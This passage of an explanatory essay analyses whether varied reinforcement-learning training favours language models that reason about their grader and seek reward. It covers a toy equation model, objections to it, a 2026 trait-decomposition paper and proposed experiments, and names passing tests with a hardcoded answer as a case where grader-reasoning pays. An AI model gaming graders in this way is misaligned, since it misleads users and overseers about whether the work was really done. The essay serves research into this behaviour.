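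The result depends heavily on the assumption that the habit carries over between tasks. If reasoning about the grader in one task did not encourage it in the next, a thousand tasks would behave like a thousand copies of the first row in the table. The model also assumes that every attempt is one of two kinds and that practice at one kind never helps the other. *Physics of RL* calls several of these assumptions unrealistic and advises against taking the details seriously.

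One reader also pointed out that working out what a grader wants may be of little use to a model without the skill to supply it, in which case the model would do better to improve the skill and skip the extra reasoning. Another doubted that general reasoning about reward would always improve faster than narrow drives, since a narrow drive may make the best strategy for its own task easier to notice. A third observed that an ability can carry over between tasks without being reward-seeking, as arithmetic does.

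The equation isn't specific to reward-seeking, so R could equally be the average reward of a model that tries to work out what the user wants and does it. That habit is as general as guessing what the grader will reward, and it should receive about as much reward in tasks where the grader scores accurately. As with Geodesic's pair of equally rewarded reasons, the habit that was more common at the start would then tend to prevail. Thinking about the grader has a lasting advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, for example where a hardcoded answer passes the tests. Varied training therefore favors general strategies, and grading errors help determine which one prevails.

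Turner had conceded in 2022 that varied training might favour thoughts about reward, and the equations give the conditions under which this would matter. Those conditions probably apply less to Anna than to a language model. Her childhood was full of different tasks, but she began it with no concept of reward, so p was zero and p(1 − p) was also zero.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more formal account called Trait Selection Decomposition, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It divides the change in how often a model shows a trait into the separate training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. The team tested it on several training methods and models.

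The o3 results do not test whether varied training favours reward-seeking, because the later checkpoints had simply had more training. *Physics of RL* proposes cleaner experiments on small language models. Researchers would first train a model to reason about its grader a known percentage of the time, and choose tasks in which such reasoning helps by a known amount. They would then train separate copies on single tasks and on larger and larger sets, and record when the reasoning takes over. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, the reasoning should be able to take over from a lower starting percentage in the copies trained on more tasks.
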